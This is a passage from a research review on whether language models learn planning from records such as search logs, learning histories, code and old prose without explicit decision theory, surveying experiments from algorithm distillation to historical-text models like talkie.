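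Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of network only on the attempts of programs that had finished learning. In most tasks, this network failed to explore or improve. When they gave both networks a history of mediocre play in the dark room, the one trained on finished programs kept playing at about that level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

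This fits the prize-and-frog problem that Ortega and colleagues describe, since an expert that walks straight to a hidden goal has information that the record leaves out. A program that is still learning gets all its information about the task from earlier observations and rewards, which are in the history.

The network did not receive the learning program's update rule, its value estimates or any explanatory text. But it did receive a reward signal after every action, which ordinary writing seldom includes, and thousands of histories from programs that applied decision theory. In the dark room, it also needed an input long enough to cover two to four attempts before it learned a nearly optimal method.

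Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect imitator would do. Write x for the history in its input, a for an action and M for a possible task. Then

P(a | x) = Σ over M of [ P(M | x) · P(a | x, M) ].

The imitator weights each task by how well it fits the history and combines the actions the original learner would take in those tasks. If x is the complete history, the learner's action depends on x alone, so the formula reduces to the learning algorithm. If x is only a recent part of the history, the imitator has to infer what the learner had found out earlier, and information about which tasks are common helps. A network can therefore appear to learn when it is partly recognising a familiar kind of task.

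The tasks were narrow. Each new dark room was the same room with the goal moved, so a rule like "explore until you find a reward, then go back to it" would account for much of what the network did. Laskin and colleagues went a little further in one test. They trained a network on slot machines where the odd-numbered arms usually gave the most reward, then tested it on machines where the even-numbered arms did. It performed nearly as well as the program it had copied, so it had not simply learned to prefer odd arms.

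Later work has mostly dealt with the method's practical limits. The method needs thousands of training runs, and *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) warns that the ability to improve within the input can fade as training continues. Ma and colleagues compress old history into a short summary. In slot machine tasks, their network retained information about which arms paid after 200 irrelevant steps, although it had trained with interruptions of only 50 steps. They also tested robot-arm tasks, but the tasks within each test still differed mainly in where things were.

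*Vintix II* (2026) is much broader, with 209 training tasks in ten domains and 46 held-out tasks. It uses a related method that, as Ma and colleagues point out, needs the optimal actions as training labels, so its records contain more information about the best actions than a learner's history does.

The histories apparently need to come from real learning. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried an easier method, adding random mistakes to one optimal policy to imitate a learner. In a dark room with safety constraints, the resulting model did badly outside its training conditions, which the paper attributes to the lack of true learning in the records. For a text corpus, this suggests that a collection of good and bad decisions is a poor substitute for a record of one person getting better at deciding.

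### Logs that belong to other problems

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks learn to search, as the gains from search logs seem to suggest. In the training data, it placed the A* log of a different maze between each maze and its correct solution, so the log described different walls, a different start and a different goal.

The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on 50,000. They counted any valid path as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

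| Training records | New network, mazes without loops | New network, mazes with random walls | Qwen3-8B, mazes without loops | Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar mazes with long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 10.0% | – | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct logs and plans | 79.9% | 56.2% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped logs and plans | 83.3% | 89.1% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The new networks trained on swapped logs did at least as well as those trained on correct logs. The networks trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given, yet they usually solved it. Further training with rewards raised the score on mazes without loops to 99.5 per cent for the network trained on swapped logs and 89.6 per cent for the one trained on correct logs. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from a different random starting point, the network trained on swapped logs still had an advantage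 on mazes with random walls.

A swapped log can still be useful. It is a real A* run on some maze, so it contains information about grids and which cells are adjacent, and writing it lets the network do more computation before it answers. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from the same research group, suggests that the logs help because they give the network a consistent pattern to fit. In support of this explanation, Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the logs and recovered when they swapped them all.

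The large gap on mazes with random walls may overstate the disadvantage of training on correct logs. Across all the test mazes, the network trained on correct logs produced malformed logs 31 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the network trained on swapped logs. Some of the first network's failures may therefore come from difficulty producing long outputs rather than difficulty searching.

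The Qwen3-8B results also point the other way, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with the rest. Swapped logs gave no gain over plans alone. Correct logs raised the score on unfamiliar corridor mazes by 21 points, but on cave-like mazes plans alone did best. Qwen3-8B's earlier training may already have covered grids well enough that irrelevant logs added nothing.

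A few months earlier, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argued for the opposite view, that a model that accurately predicts search logs must have internalised the parts of the search, because it couldn't otherwise produce the next line. That seems right about writing the log. But the swapped logs show that writing a log and finding the path can be separate skills, so a model's accuracy at writing logs doesn't prove that it relies on that skill to find the path.

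Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give the clearest indication of when the content of the records matters. Their team overlaps with Valmeekam and colleagues', so this isn't an independent check. They trained small networks on artificial school mathematics problems, where the answer depends on a chain of calculations. A network trained on working taken from other problems still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but its score fell to 30 per cent at eleven operations and 20 per cent at fifteen. A network trained on correct working scored 98.8 per cent at fifteen. Always answering zero would score about 15 per cent.

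A likely explanation is that a network can do a few steps internally, regardless of what it writes, but needs to write down intermediate results when the chain is long. This limit may not show up in mazes, because the path is a long written answer that the network can work out one cell at a time.

### A search procedure or a better mapping

For Countdown, the evidence favours the view that the model learned a search procedure. The solution is part of the log, so a log about other numbers would earn no score. The content of the log also affects what the model writes next. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) gave a model trained on such logs the first part of a correct solution and let it continue. Its training data contained no such openings, yet it found solutions from them, more often when the opening was longer. The model was searching,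 but only in one game and in a format it had copied.

In the maze experiments, higher accuracy doesn't show whether a network is searching or has only learned a better mapping from mazes to plans. Valmeekam and colleagues checked the original networks from Lehnert and colleagues and found that many correct plans followed invalid logs. They also trained their own network on correct logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 68 per cent of new mazes that needed logs in that range, but only 16 per cent of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. A* works the same way at any length, so the network had not learned it in general form. A more direct test would be to change one cost in the middle of a log and see whether the plan changes to match.

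A mapping may also involve something like a search inside the network. *Spectral Journey* (2025) finds that networks that predict shortest paths without writing a log rely on a learned measure of distance. It also describes earlier work on a six-layer network that finds paths through trees by repeating a step in each layer. A network could therefore learn a limited search from finished paths alone, but the number of layers would restrict how far it can look.

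Algorithm distillation is the best evidence that a network can acquire a procedure from records, because its networks improved on tasks whose answers they couldn't have stored. They acquired a way of learning from rewards within one family of tasks, and nobody has shown that it carries over to planning a route from a map.

Even if a developer removed search logs and learning histories along with the textbooks, a model that later trains with rewards could still learn to search. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a network can learn depth-first search from only a reward for reaching the goal. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before backing up. The network learns this procedure on shallow trees, and it then works on deep ones.

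## Code and worked procedures in large training corpora

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided exactly what went into each record. In an ordinary training corpus, it is harder to separate records of planning from decision theory, especially in code, because a routing program is a product of planning that also implements the theory.

The Bellman equation for shortest routes is

V(s) = min over s′ of [ c(s, s′) + V(s′) ], with V(goal) = 0.

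A delivery company's software might contain these five lines of Python, a common programming language:

```python
def remaining(s):
    if s == goal:
        return 0
    totals = [cost[s, t] + remaining(t) for t in roads[s]]
    return min(totals)
```

The second and third lines set the goal's value to zero, and the fourth and fifth compute the minimum in the equation. On the delivery map, remaining(depot) gives 8. The function works only on a map without loops or dead ends, and it recalculates a place's value for every route that passes through it. Adding a sixth line, "@cache", above the function makes Python store and reuse each value. The program then no longer has to go through every route, which is how dynamic programming reduces computation.

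A filter for prose about decision theory would miss this code, which contains neither Bellman's name nor any explanation. The same recursion, with different variable names, appears in spelling checkers and in programs that break paragraphs into lines. It is also a standard way to compare protein sequences, so the company with the protein designer would probably want to keep some of this code.

The code omits the textbook's explanation of why the method works and how the same idea applies to stock levels or failing machines. A model could learn to complete such functions and still not use the idea when someone asks it for a route in words. Removing the code would also be difficult. A developer can find nearly all the code in a language such as Rust from the file names, but finding one algorithm means recognising it in every language, whatever names the programmer chose.

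### Tracing an answer back to documents

The direct way to measure what a document contributes is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, this usually takes too much computing, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*. These estimate how the model's probability for an answer would change if the training gave a document slightly more weight. For a document x, the score is

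score(x) = ∇f · H⁻¹( −∇L(x) ).

L(x) is the model's loss on the document, and −∇L(x) is the direction in which its parameters would move to make the document more probable. H⁻¹ adjusts this movement for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and ∇f shows whether the adjusted movement makes the answer more probable too. A score of 1 means including the document multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7, and a negative score means the document makes the answer less probable.

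In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models trained on the same data, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. They scored 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. A typical factual question asked for the tallest mountain in the world. The reasoning questions asked for the result of arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a simple equation.

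Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 top-scoring passages for each question for its answer. They found it for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For the reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in passages that scored lower. If the models did sums by recalling them, passages containing steps such as "7 − 4 = 3" should have scored highly.

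At least one passage showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, was among the 100 highest-scoring passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One such passage was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line, with a separate case for vertical lines. It relates to the slope formula much as the five lines of Python relate to the Bellman equation.

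The same passages also tended to help with different questions of one type. In one example from Ruis and colleagues, the passages' scores for two questions with the same steps but different numbers correlated at 0.89 across all 5 million passages, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a pair with the same task but a different layout, the correlation was 0.55, so layout accounts for part of the agreement. For a slope question and a similar-looking question that required no reasoning, it was only 0.2. The pattern was weak for linear equations, where the correlation averaged 0.16. Ruis and colleagues found no evidence that passages about one type of problem helped with another.

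The question-and-answer site StackExchange supplied ten times its expected share of the passages with the top influence scores for reasoning questions, and other code sources supplied twice theirs. Both were similarly over-represented among the passages that made the answers less probable, so this doesn't show that code helps on balance.

The influential passages included both statements of a procedure and applications of it, and the scores don't show how well either model would do with applications alone. Finding a slope is also much simpler than planning, since it takes one formula and requires no comparison of alternatives. If planning works similarly, programs for finding shortest routes would help with many questions about routes but perhaps with nothing else.

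The scores are estimates, and they cover only a sample of the training data. Rare passages outside the sample might matter more, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such basic arithmetic. They checked the method on a smaller scale by removing high-scoring documents from fine-tuning data and retraining, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture.

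When both models answered the same question, their scores for the 5 million passages had an average correlation of 0.02. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model relies on very different documents, although errors in the approximations could also explain the low correlation. Either way, a list of influential documents made with a small model would be a poor guide to choosing what to delete from a large model's training data.

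### Training with more code and with less

Training separate models on different amounts of code gives more direct evidence. In an early comparison, reported in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained partly on code did better on most reasoning tests than text-only models with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) that the model trained on code had also seen more data, about 42 billion tokens against 26.5 billion.

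In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0 to 100 per cent. Scores on language reasoning tests were highest at 25 per cent code, where they were 3.4 per cent better, in relative terms, than with no code. Scores on factual knowledge fell by the same proportion. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools results from existing models, puts the best share for language reasoning at 15 to 25 per cent.

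Aryabumi and colleagues report that their larger gains came from changing the order of the training data. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text did 8.8 per cent better on reasoning than a text-only model. They conclude that code is important for abilities far beyond programming.

Petty and colleagues found a narrower benefit. They trained small models either by replacing some text with code or by adding code to a fixed amount of text. Both ways, code helped with arithmetic and with translating sentences into a formal notation, but hurt on tests of general knowledge and some purely linguistic skills. Since the harm appeared even when the amount of text was fixed, it doesn't come only from having less text.

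In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Fang and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the broad claim. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs, without comments, from documents that mix code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They then removed only the standalone programs and replaced them with more of everything else. Programming skill fell sharply, with one model's score on a standard programming test dropping from 47 to 18 per cent. But models trained with the standalone programs scored, on average, 14.4 per cent lower on mathematics than models trained without them.

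The conference abstract of *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* calls the influence of code on other domains "limited", which is milder than the finding in the full paper. The detailed results also need some caution because they conflict on a set of olympiad problems, where code reduced the score by 47 per cent in the main experiment but all four additional models in the appendix did better with code. On another set of difficult problems, all four did better without code, and their average mathematics scores were 1.3 to 5 points higher without it.

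*DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows that the order of training can matter. A model trained only on 150 billion tokens of mathematics scored 20.5 per cent on school word problems. Training it first on 400 billion tokens of code raised the score to 21.9 per cent, but mixing the code and mathematics lowered it to 17.6 per cent.

| Comparison | Relative change with code | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
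| Aryabumi and colleagues, 25% code mixed in | +3.4% | Language reasoning |
| Aryabumi and colleagues, code first, then mostly text | +8.8% | Language reasoning |
| *DeepSeekMath*, code first, then mathematics | +6.8% | School mathematics |
| *DeepSeekMath*, code and mathematics mixed | −14.1% | School mathematics |
| Zhao and colleagues, standalone programs mixed in | −14.4% | Mathematics at several levels |

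The order of training is therefore one likely reason for the disagreement, and the definition of code is another. In Aryabumi and colleagues' code-first model, a fifth of the "code" was markup such as web pages and formatted documents, which contain much ordinary knowledge. Zhao and colleagues kept mixed documents in both of the models they compared, so they measured what programs alone add when a model already has the explanations.

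When Zhao and colleagues removed the programs, they replaced them partly with mathematics. The data that kept the programs therefore had less mathematics, which may explain some of the apparent harm from code.

More code can appear to help or harm reasoning, depending on which tests are averaged. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that as the share of code rose from 25 to 45 per cent, scores fell on two tests of physical common sense and tended to rise on tests of social reasoning.

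Zhao and colleagues suspect that earlier gains came from worked reasoning in mixed documents. To test a related idea, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from ordinary text, then used it to select mathematical solutions structured like code, with subgoals, cases and checks set out in order. When these solutions replaced some of the ordinary mathematics, the average mathematics score rose by 17.6 per cent, but scores on easy problems fell. The selected solutions were very long, which may account for part of the gain.

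If Zhao and colleagues are right, a company that doesn't need its model to program could remove standalone code along with the textbooks and lose little besides programming ability. That would remove many explicit shortest-path programs. The mixed documents, which include forum answers that explain how to write a scheduler, would be harder to give up because they seem to support reasoning in general.

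This is still an inference from tests of other skills, since none of these researchers measured planning separately. Programming contests come closest to testing it, because many of their problems require dynamic programming. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, adding mathematics to the training data raised the score on problems from one contest site by 37 per cent. But in one of the additional models the score fell from 5.9 to 1.2 per cent, and with scores this low neither change means much.

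### Small amounts of algorithmic data

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, briefly trained models on the output of simple algorithms before training them on ordinary data. In some examples, the model is given a list of random symbols and has to predict the same list in sorted order. Others involve removing duplicates or merging two lists. The data contains no words, facts about the world or explanations of the algorithms.

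They then trained each model on web text, code with documentation, or informal mathematics, and measured how much of this data it needed to match the loss of a model without the early training.

| Ordinary data | Full amount | Algorithmic data first | Share of ordinary data then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million tokens | 55% |
| Documented code | 1 billion tokens | 2.1 million tokens | 67% |
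| Informal mathematics | 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million tokens | 86% |

For web text, each algorithmic token replaced about 140 ordinary ones. The conference abstract of *Procedural Pretraining* says that as little as 0.1 per cent algorithmic data can improve on standard training. That figure matches 2.1 million tokens in the mathematics case, but reducing the ordinary data needed to 86 per cent of the usual amount took about five times as much algorithmic data.

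The benefit seems to depend on the data's structure. In tests on very small models, it disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each sequence, which kept the same symbols but destroyed the pattern. Different algorithms also helped with different skills. Training on balanced brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10 to 98 per cent, while training on a cellular automaton, a simple rule that repeatedly updates a row of cells, helped with one form of addition. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, still showed clear gains.

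This result shows that a model can gain something general from an algorithm's inputs and outputs without reading a description of the algorithm. It is not evidence that a model can learn to plan from such data, because sorting a list involves no costs, no goal to reach by several routes and no choice that affects later choices. Loss on web text also does not measure planning. A test closer to planning would start one model on small maps paired with their shortest routes and another on the same maps with the routes shuffled. It would then train both on text without decision theory and compare their plans in new domains.

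Planning material that makes up 0.1 per cent of a filtered corpus might have a much smaller effect than the same quantity of algorithmic data had on Jiang and colleagues' models. Those models saw the algorithmic data first and in concentrated form, whereas shortest-path programs and worked schedules are scattered throughout a real corpus.

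## Stories, instructions and text older than decision theory

A training corpus also contains a lot of planning in plain prose. Suppose a carrier writes in his memoirs that he meant to reach the market by noon, found the bridge down, turned back, and lost an hour going round by the hill. That sentence gives his goal, the obstacle, the option that failed, the time he lost and the route he took instead, whereas a bare trace of the trip would record only the places he passed through.

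Instructions can cover situations that a record of one attempt can't. A recipe can include a precondition, such as adding the eggs once the butter has melted, and a way to rescue a sauce that has separated. The rescue is valuable because a model trained to imitate an expert does worst in situations the expert never got into, and a good cook's sauces rarely separate. Repair manuals deal mostly with things that have already gone wrong.

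But writers leave out whatever they expect readers to fill in. Few recipes tell the cook to open the refrigerator. The carrier doesn't list the roads he never considered or how long they would have taken, so readers can't tell from his memoirs whether the hill road was the best choice.

Selective reporting distorts how often plans appear to succeed. Suppose 100 expeditions try a short cut across the ice and 10 get through. If 8 of the 10 successful leaders publish an account and only 9 of the other 90 do, 8 of the 17 published accounts, or 47 per cent, describe a success. A model that estimated the chance of success from these accounts would put it at nearly five times the true figure. In fiction the author decides the outcome, and a desperate plan may work because the story has to continue. A model can still learn from novels what people want and which steps usually come first, but not how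 often real plans succeed.

### What earlier experiments got out of prose

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model can infer goals the text doesn't state. Representing what sort of person wrote a document and what that person wants helps a model predict how it continues. If a model infers that the carrier wants to reach the market, it can predict that he will look for another road when he finds the bridge down. Andreas surveyed findings of this kind in the models of the time, though he also called those models error-prone. An inferred goal makes some next steps more likely, but it doesn't give the model a method for finding good ones. The writer's goal can also differ from the character's. For example, a novelist who wants suspense may send the carrier down the wrong road.

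*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) tested whether language models can produce usable plans from what they learned in training. The researchers asked GPT-3 and Codex, a related model trained on code, for the steps of household tasks, with no further training. Many of the plans read sensibly but could not be carried out in the test environment. The researchers therefore scored each plan both on how closely its steps and their order matched a human-written plan and on whether the environment could execute it. A plan for pouring a glass of milk can closely match the human-written one but fail to execute because it leaves out opening the refrigerator. More plans could be executed when a second language model was used to replace each step with the most similar action the environment allowed.

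In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on records of people playing text-based games, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "open the trapdoor". The model learned to propose a short list of promising commands, and a reinforcement learning program ranked them by the score they were likely to lead to. On games that the language model had not seen in training, the combination scored 69 per cent higher on average than the previous best system. On half of those games, it roughly matched or beat systems that received a list of the valid commands.

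General skill at games therefore carried over from one game to another. But the records supplied the candidate moves, and a program built on decision theory chose among them. Núñez-Molina and colleagues later divided the work similarly, between a network that learned the rules and a conventional planner that used them.

More recent tests show how much a trained model can depend on the everyday meanings of words. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* compares the programs that language models write when a planning domain has its usual names, names from a different everyday situation, or meaningless names. In the Ferry domain, the best program solved every problem with either set of ordinary names but only 2 per cent with meaningless ones. In Heavy, a packing domain, the score fell from 100 per cent to zero, while in Delivery the names made no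 difference. Ordinary prose is a likely source of this help, because models learn from it what ferries are for. Stronger models seem to need the help less, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well without ordinary names in Corrêa and colleagues' test.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares the small model Gemma-2-2B before and after its training to follow instructions. It uses "planning" in a narrower sense, for cases where a model internally represents a later word and that representation influences the words before it. Both versions planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others, so the instruction training had refined the ability without creating it. The ability must then come from the general training text, but that text mixes stories, recipes, code and probably decision theory. An experimenter could test how much the stories or the how-to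 pages contribute by training otherwise equal models without them. A cruder way to exclude decision theory is to train a model only on text written before the field existed.

### Decision theory in print by 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

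Most of sequential decision theory is younger than talkie's text, though some of its central ideas are much older.

| Date | Work | Idea | In English by the end of 1930? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1654 | Pascal's letters to Fermat on an interrupted game | Working out values backwards from the end | Yes, in later accounts |
| 1875 | Cayley's lottery problem in the *Educational Times* | The best rule for when to stop drawing | Yes |
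| 1913 | Zermelo on chess | One side can force a win, or both can force at least a draw | No, in German |
| 1928 | Von Neumann on parlour games | The result each player can guarantee when one's gain is the other's loss | No, in German |
| 1928 | Ramsey on saving | How much a nation should save each year for the best total over time | Yes |
| 1940s | Wald on sequential analysis | When to stop collecting evidence and decide | No |
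| 1950s | Bellman on dynamic programming | One general method for multi-stage decisions | No |

Cayley's problem is a real sequential decision. In a small version, a player draws from four tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds, and may either keep the first ticket or give it up and accept whatever comes second. After drawing the 1, the remaining tickets average 3 pounds, so the player should draw again. The same is true after drawing the 2, when the rest average 8/3. After the 3 they average only 7/3, so the player should stop, and should obviously keep the 4. The value of the game is

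(3 + 8/3 + 3 + 4) / 4 ≈ 3.17 pounds.

At each ticket the player compares stopping with the value of going on, as in the Bellman equation, although here the player chooses the larger value. Cayley gave readers the solution to one puzzle, not a method like Bellman's that they could also apply to stock levels and machines. Talkie's text should therefore lack the general theory and its vocabulary, and probably also the work of Zermelo and von Neumann, since the text is mainly English.

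Records of planning were plentiful by then. Newspapers had run chess columns for about a century, and strong players often commented on the moves, so these columns are planning traces annotated by people. Railway timetables gave finished schedules but not the alternatives the schedulers rejected. Campaign histories described what a general wanted, what went wrong and what he did about it, though the historians wrote knowing who had won.

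These records may not have reached the models in readable form. All the text comes from scanned paper, and Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Transcription software has the most trouble with complicated layouts, and timetables are among the most complicated in print.

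*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The cleaning process removed passages with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols. Chess notation of the period writes a knight move as "Kt-KB3", for example, so the filter may well have removed many records of chess games. In any case, almost 98 per cent of the text comes from library books, and the listed sources do not include newspaper columns.

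### Later text that gets through

A cutoff date also lets some later text through. Talkie's output includes facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and Levine and colleagues report that it also includes facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some of the leaked text therefore dates from the 1940s, the decade of Wald's main work and of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory. The cutoff can't rule out that decision theory got in too, though the political facts don't prove that it did.

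Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated library records. A catalogue may date every volume of a periodical by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be given a Victorian date. This error is especially likely to affect decision theory because much of it first appeared in journals. Bellman's 1954 survey of dynamic programming, for example, came out in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, which began in the 1890s.

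Luo and colleagues also asked several historical models about events after their cutoffs. The chat version of talkie showed knowledge of only 0.9 per cent of them, even by a lenient standard that ignored the year. But it recalled only 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff by the strict standard, which required the right year. If a model can't recall most of its training data, its failure to answer a question doesn't show that the answer was missing from that data.

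### Everyday steps, Python and software repairs

On average, talkie scores below its twin on standard tests, but Levine and colleagues found the two similar at basic language understanding and at working with numbers. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge.

HellaSwag, a test of common sense, comes closer to planning because a model has to pick which of four options is the most likely continuation of a short description. Luo and colleagues kept only the items on fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing. They then had a modern language model rewrite items from this set in nineteenth-century prose.

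| Model | Modern wording | Nineteenth-century wording |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (text up to 2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (text up to 2025) | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Rewording the test items cut Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than 2. Much of an old-text model's apparent lack of ability is probably unfamiliarity with modern prose, though the rewording may also have changed how hard the items were. The test measures little of a model's ability to choose steps to reach a goal, since the model only has to recognise what usually comes next.

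As a harder test, Levine and colleagues gave old-text and web-trained models a standard set of Python problems. Each prompt included a few working programs as examples, and a model had 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones but improved slowly with scale. Their correct answers were all either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

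In the best of these answers, talkie reversed a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes text by adding 5 to each letter's position in the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z". Talkie had to write the decoding function, and it copied the line that does the addition, changing the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might also be a lucky edit, since a model with 100 attempts can try many one-character changes. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the writer Sloan (2026) took the Python results to mean that a model from the past can't really learn to program.

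No one seems to have published a direct test of such a model on planning problems. The closest work is *talkie-1930-coder*, by a developer with the user name ricdomolm, which reports on versions of talkie and its twin that were both trained further on 100,000 logs of a program repairing software. Such a repair takes many steps, including finding the right file, changing it and running the tests.

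On 446 real software problems, the talkie version solved 4.48 per cent on average and the twin's version 5.75 per cent, or about 20 problems against 26. The talkie version's results ranged from 16 to 23 problems over five runs, so some of the difference may be chance. Both scores are very low for this kind of training. In *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025), modern models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters reached 18.6 and 26.8 per cent on a slightly different set of problems. Two models that can make only the easiest repairs will get similar scores even if one is much better prepared for harder ones, so the small gap after training on the same traces may understate the advantage the twin got from web text full of code. The traces also contain modern code, so the talkie version no longer represents a model limited to old text.

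### A fair test of planning

The talkie-lm project offers the twin for controlled comparisons. A planning test should use the base version of each model, because Levine and colleagues trained talkie's chat version partly on ratings and conversations from Anthropic's Claude models, which were presumably trained on plenty of decision theory. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, also distinguishes between the base and chat versions, but on grounds of copyright.

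The problems would have to be small, because GPT-3.5 solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' competition problems, and talkie is weaker. In April 2026 talkie's developers were still training a GPT-3-level successor. The problems could involve carriers, parcels and roads, with each problem described once in modern prose and once in the prose of the 1920s. Each prompt would include a few solved examples without explaining the method. A program would carry out each plan and accept only those that reached the goal, since a plausible plan may leave out a necessary step. Choosing the shortest first road should lead to a longer route overall on some maps, and choosing the shortest last road should do so on others.

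The experimenter would first check how often each model picks a legal single step, because frequent errors there could alone explain a low score on long plans. If the models differed in planning, one model's score would drop faster than the other's as problems got longer, or one would choose legal steps that don't lead to the goal.

Even then, a win for the twin couldn't be attributed to decision theory, because its text also has cleaner spelling, computer code and ninety more years of writing on other subjects. To isolate the effect of the theory, the experimenter could train one copy of talkie further on a plain-English account of dynamic programming without worked examples, and another copy on the same amount of text about geometry. The difference between the copies would measure what the theory adds to a model already trained on the records. Doing the same with the twin would show whether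 the account helps a model that has probably read the theory already.

Someone would also have to search talkie's training text for leaked theory. Willison quotes Levine saying the team will do its best to share the text, or at least the scripts that rebuild it. If the search found nothing and talkie still planned well on long problems, that would be good evidence that a model can learn to plan without the general theory. Failure would be harder to interpret, because bad transcription or the model's size could also cause it.

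## Experiments that withhold the training data for a skill

No published study appears to have removed decision theory from a training corpus, kept the records of planning, and then measured how well the model plans. The closest experiments remove either facts, such as medical knowledge or the capitals of countries, or demonstrations. Removing demonstrations is nearly the reverse of the company's filter, which would remove the explanations and keep the demonstrations.

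These experiments are therefore indirect evidence, but they do measure how much of a *withheld skill* a model learns anyway. A skill is withheld when researchers remove examples of it from the training data or from the training loss. Several of the experiments also measure how quickly the model learns the rest of the skill once researchers supply the missing examples.

### Grammar from indirect evidence

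Researchers have used this design to study how models learn grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes removing every sentence that contains a certain construction, training a model on the rest, and testing it on that construction. The models lost little accuracy, even though they were small and trained on little text.

*Under the Influence* (2026) reviews similar work. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days", where "a" oddly goes with a plural, from the training text and found that models still handled them because the text contained related constructions. Oba and colleagues instead added invented words to the training text, in sentences that either directly showed how the word behaves or only implied it. The models learned only from the direct evidence, so the models in the other studies may have learned from direct examples that the filters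 missed.

Such leftovers are easy to miss because the relevant sentences can be very rare. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), researchers removed questions like "Is the dog that barked asleep?", which made up only 0.22 per cent of the sentences in a corpus of 100 million words. They deliberately set the filter to remove too much and checked a sample of the remaining text by hand. A filter for decision theory would need similar care, since a paragraph in a forum answer can explain why the lowest total is the right thing to compare.

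### Chess without practice at answering check

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Its main example is the reply to check in chess. The rules require a player whose king is under attack to move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. A king is in check in about 7 per cent of positions.

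The method, target thinning, keeps every move in the model's input but leaves some of its predictions out of the training loss. Only a fraction f of the replies to check count towards the loss, so the model gets no direct training on the rest. The measure of skill compares the probability the model gives to legal escapes with the probability it gives to moves that leave the king under attack.

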